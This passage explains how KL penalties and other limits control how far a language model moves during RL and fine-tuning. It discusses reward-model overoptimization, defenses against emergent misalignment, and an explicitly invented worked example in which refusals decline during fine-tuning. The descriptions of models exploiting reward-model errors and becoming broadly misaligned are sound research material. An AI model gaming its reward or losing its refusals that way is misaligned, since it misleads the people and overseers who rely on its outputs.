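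A limit on the KL of each training round controls how fast the model changes, but not how far it moves in total. Suppose a model's actions follow a normal distribution with fixed variance, and each round shifts the mean enough to give a KL of 0.01 nats from the previous round. KL grows with the square of the shift, so if 100 rounds all push in the same direction, the final KL from the starting model is 100 nats. If the directions are random, it averages 1 nat. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) observed growth like the first case. KL from the initial model rose roughly with the square of the number of steps, even though PPO's objective discourages large changes from a recent version of the model.

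To limit total change, developers penalize KL from a fixed reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual implementation, in which each token incurs a penalty of

β · ( log π(token) − log π₀(token) )

and the reward for the whole answer arrives at the end. A larger coefficient β keeps the model closer to the reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes much of the research in this area as a study of how to spend a "KL budget". A fixed β doesn't set that budget directly, since a task with larger rewards will pull the model farther. According to Kwa and colleagues, developers therefore often adjust β during training to hold KL near a target. This turns the penalty into an approximate limit, with the run continuing at the limit instead of ending there.

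### When a KL penalty acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues studied what a KL penalty adds beyond stopping training sooner. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

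As RL continued, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

d · (A − B · log d)

where A and B depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = e^(A/B − 1), so a best KL at which to stop does exist. Finding it requires gold scores, which in practice means human judgments.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, every run followed the same curve of gold score against KL. A stronger penalty acted like early stopping in that it only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve. For a given KL, penalized runs did get higher proxy scores, but no measurable gain in gold score. The experiment used one setup with mostly default settings, and the researchers warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. It also measured only answer quality on the training task, so two models with the same gold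 score and KL could still have forgotten different things.

A KL limit that suits one method may also be much too strict or too loose for another. The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. RL had a much higher KL when it reached similar scores.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. A KL penalty on its own prevented the late decline only at a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When several reward models scored each answer conservatively, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss of performance.

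*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But adding a correction for answer length changed the relation between KL and quality, so runs with different objectives may follow different curves.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to think that the route matters. Ackermann and colleagues argue that models exploit a reward model's errors at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the weights lowers the score a lot. Penalizing the squared length of the gradient steers training toward flatter regions. In their experiments this worked better than a KL penalty and didn't require the model to stay near its starting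 point. Periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty also led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete.

How large should a KL budget be? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie it to the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. In their model, the improvement in true reward is at most

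σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising K beyond the logarithm gains nothing and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. With p = 0.01, the useful budget is 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 nats for a million. Ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats.

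Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights sampled answers. The square-root and logarithm pattern accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their experiments. RL needs much more KL to achieve the same improvement, so a developer can't use these KL limits for RL.

Some developers now train without a KL limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large RL projects on reasoning that dropped the KL term, one of them on the grounds that the model should be free to move far from its starting point if that improves its reasoning. The paper calls a KL limit a last-resort hedge because it restricts the damage from a flawed reward without correcting the reward.

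### KL penalties in supervised fine-tuning

Ordinary SFT trains the model to give each demonstrated token a probability of 1. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* that adding a forward KL penalty with coefficient λ, computed on the training answers, replaces that target with a mixture. The demonstrated token gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and the pretrained model's distribution gets the rest. If the pretrained model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.1, the target at λ = 1 is 0.55. The penalty therefore weakens the training signal by the same proportion at every token, whether the token reflects an important decision or a stylistic habit.

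The table compares two models with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on recordings of an AI agent fixing software. It gives the number of software problems each model solved out of 89, and its total out of 518 on three older skills (science questions, tool use and coding).

| Training method | KL per token, Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-4B: new, old | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: new, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54, 322 | 18, 325 |
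| SFT | 0.073 | 59, 281 | 31, 257 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 0.043 | 57, 279 | 16, 303 |
| Proximal SFT | 0.003 | 53, 317 | 12, 321 |
| PG-SFT | 0.008 | 59, 322 | 27, 326 |
| Same weight on every token | 0.006 | 50, 326 | Not tested |

On Qwen3.5-4B, the KL penalty cut KL by about 40 percent but preserved none of the old skills. On the other model, it cut KL by more than half and recovered 46 of the 68 lost points, but the model then solved fewer software problems than before training. Li, Liang and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty doesn't reliably preserve old skills. That is fair, although the results on the second model suggest that the penalty can preserve them at the expense of learning. Proximal SFT, which uses PPO's limit on how far the model can move from a recent version of itself, stayed closest to the pretrained model and learned the least.

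The paper's own method, PG-SFT, varies the weight on the demonstration from one turn of the recording to the next. It shows the pretrained model the action that comes next and measures how much this hint raises the probability of the demonstrated text. Turns with a larger increase get more weight. In the last row of the table, every token instead got PG-SFT's average weight of 0.35. That model had about the same KL as the PG-SFT model and kept about as many old skills in total, but it solved nine fewer software problems. These differences are small and come from very few training runs, but they fit the general point that average KL doesn't determine what a model has learned.

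Marek and colleagues had much better results with a KL penalty, probably because they applied it to stand-ins for the earlier training data and left the model free to change on the new task. In one test, they fine-tuned a 205-million-weight model on mathematical text. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, and text the model had generated worked as well as real pretraining data. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

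They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get old text, they gave the model only the marker that begins a document and let it write. A KL penalty on this text almost completely prevented losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on another model's pretraining data. Ordinary training on that data, without the penalty, made forgetting worse because it taught the model new text instead of preserving its predictions. The tests measured only knowledge, so they don't show whether text generated this way also protects refusals or conversational habits.

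The penalty can still conflict with learning when a model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million weights that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could learn Spanish only by forgetting English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target loss even after 100 epochs. A rule that stops at a target loss would not have ended those runs, so it also needs a step limit.

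### Limits as a defense against emergent misalignment

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models can't inspect every dataset for side effects, but it can control the training procedure. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether such controls prevent narrow training from causing broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. A good defense would stop the harm from spreading to unrelated questions but still let the model learn its training data, since customers couldn't use a method that blocks all learning. They also trained the model on two harmless tasks, one using arithmetic symbols with swapped meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication, and the other using questions in Faroese.

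The table averages misalignment over the four harmful datasets and arithmetic accuracy over three versions of the swapped symbols. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, training subject | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
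| 5 percent selected safe examples | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 percent of the broad misalignment. It also roughly halved what the model learned from the harmful data and prevented it from learning the swapped arithmetic. Learning to answer in Faroese was unaffected, perhaps because answering in a rare language contradicts the original model less than giving "+" a new meaning does.

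The strength of the penalty sets this trade-off. On the medical data, a coefficient of 0.03 halved misalignment on unrelated questions, from 19.8 to 10.3 percent, with no loss of learning. At 0.1, misalignment on unrelated questions fell to 1.6 percent, but misalignment on medical questions also dropped, from 52 to 36 percent. At 0.3, the model learned little. The pattern was similar in RL on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent without a penalty, to 88 percent with a coefficient of 0.1 and to 78 percent with 0.3. At 1.0, accuracy fell to 61 percent, below where it started.

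These coefficients mean little outside their own experiment. In the formula from Li, Liang and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.1 would still put 91 percent of the weight on the training answer, so it should hardly prevent a model from learning arithmetic. The two studies may average the KL term differently or measure it in different directions. Reporting the KL each run reached would make the results easier to compare.

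The feature-distance penalty, adapted from Mukhoti and colleagues, had almost no effect on anything, even when Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength a hundredfold. A penalty that constrained the hidden states should have reduced learning at least a little, so this one was probably too weak at every strength they tried. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against feature distance as such.

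An earlier version of the paper also tested SafeLoRA, which subtracts an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's to find an "alignment" direction for each matrix. After training, SafeLoRA projects any LoRA update that points too far from that direction. The model learned well and stayed coherent, but broad misalignment remained. Because SafeLoRA restricts an update's direction but not its length, this result doesn't show how well a cap on weight distance would work.

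Mixing in safe examples worked best on this model, and it places no limit on distance. The researchers chose examples that were much more predictable to an aligned model than to a misaligned one. Like the penalty on other prompts in the financial-advice example, this penalizes the broad solution and leaves the narrow one available. It was less effective in a model with 32 billion weights, where mixing in 5 percent safe examples reduced misalignment after medical training from 35 to 8 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for KL. Most of these figures come from single runs, with a small language model as the judge.

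Limiting a model during training also doesn't protect it if training later continues without the limit. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a KL penalty produced a model that was misaligned only on its training subject. A little more training without the penalty made the misalignment broad.

### One run under every rule

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on customer-support conversations and logs every measure at five checkpoints. The numbers are invented. KL is in nats per token, and the last three columns are percentages.

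| Step | Training loss | Weight distance | KL, support prompts | KL, general text | New task | General knowledge | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 68 | 97 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 9 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 48 | 68 | 91 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 13 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 57 | 68 | 84 |
| 400 | 0.84 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 62 | 66 | 80 |
| 800 | 0.75 | 28 | 0.12 | 0.020 | 63 | 61 | 79 |

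Each rule stops the run at the first checkpoint that reaches its limit.

| Rule | Stops at step | Held-out checks it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.04 on support prompts | 100 | New task, since the model may have learned too little; refusals |
| Training loss of 0.95 | 200 | New conversations, to detect overfitting; old abilities and refusals |
| 400 steps | 400 | All of them, and again after any change to the learning rate or batch size |
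| Weight distance of 25 | 800 | All of them, since the distance doesn't show what changed |
| KL of 0.02 on general text | 800 | Refusals and other behavior that general text rarely involves |

The model reaches a distance of 28, past the weight limit of 25, because the developer didn't check the distance between steps 400 and 800. Over those 400 steps, its general knowledge score drops 5 points while its score on the new task rises by 1. Checking every 50 steps would have revealed sooner that the model had passed the limit, but not whether 25 was a sensible limit.

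Refusals fall fastest at the start, when every distance is still small. KL on general text is only 0.001 at step 100 because few of those passages contain a harmful request, so the average barely changes, as in the example of one prompt in a thousand. KL measured on harmful requests would probably have risen immediately. But to include those requests, the developer would have had to suspect already that customer-support data could weaken refusals, and could then have tested refusals directly.
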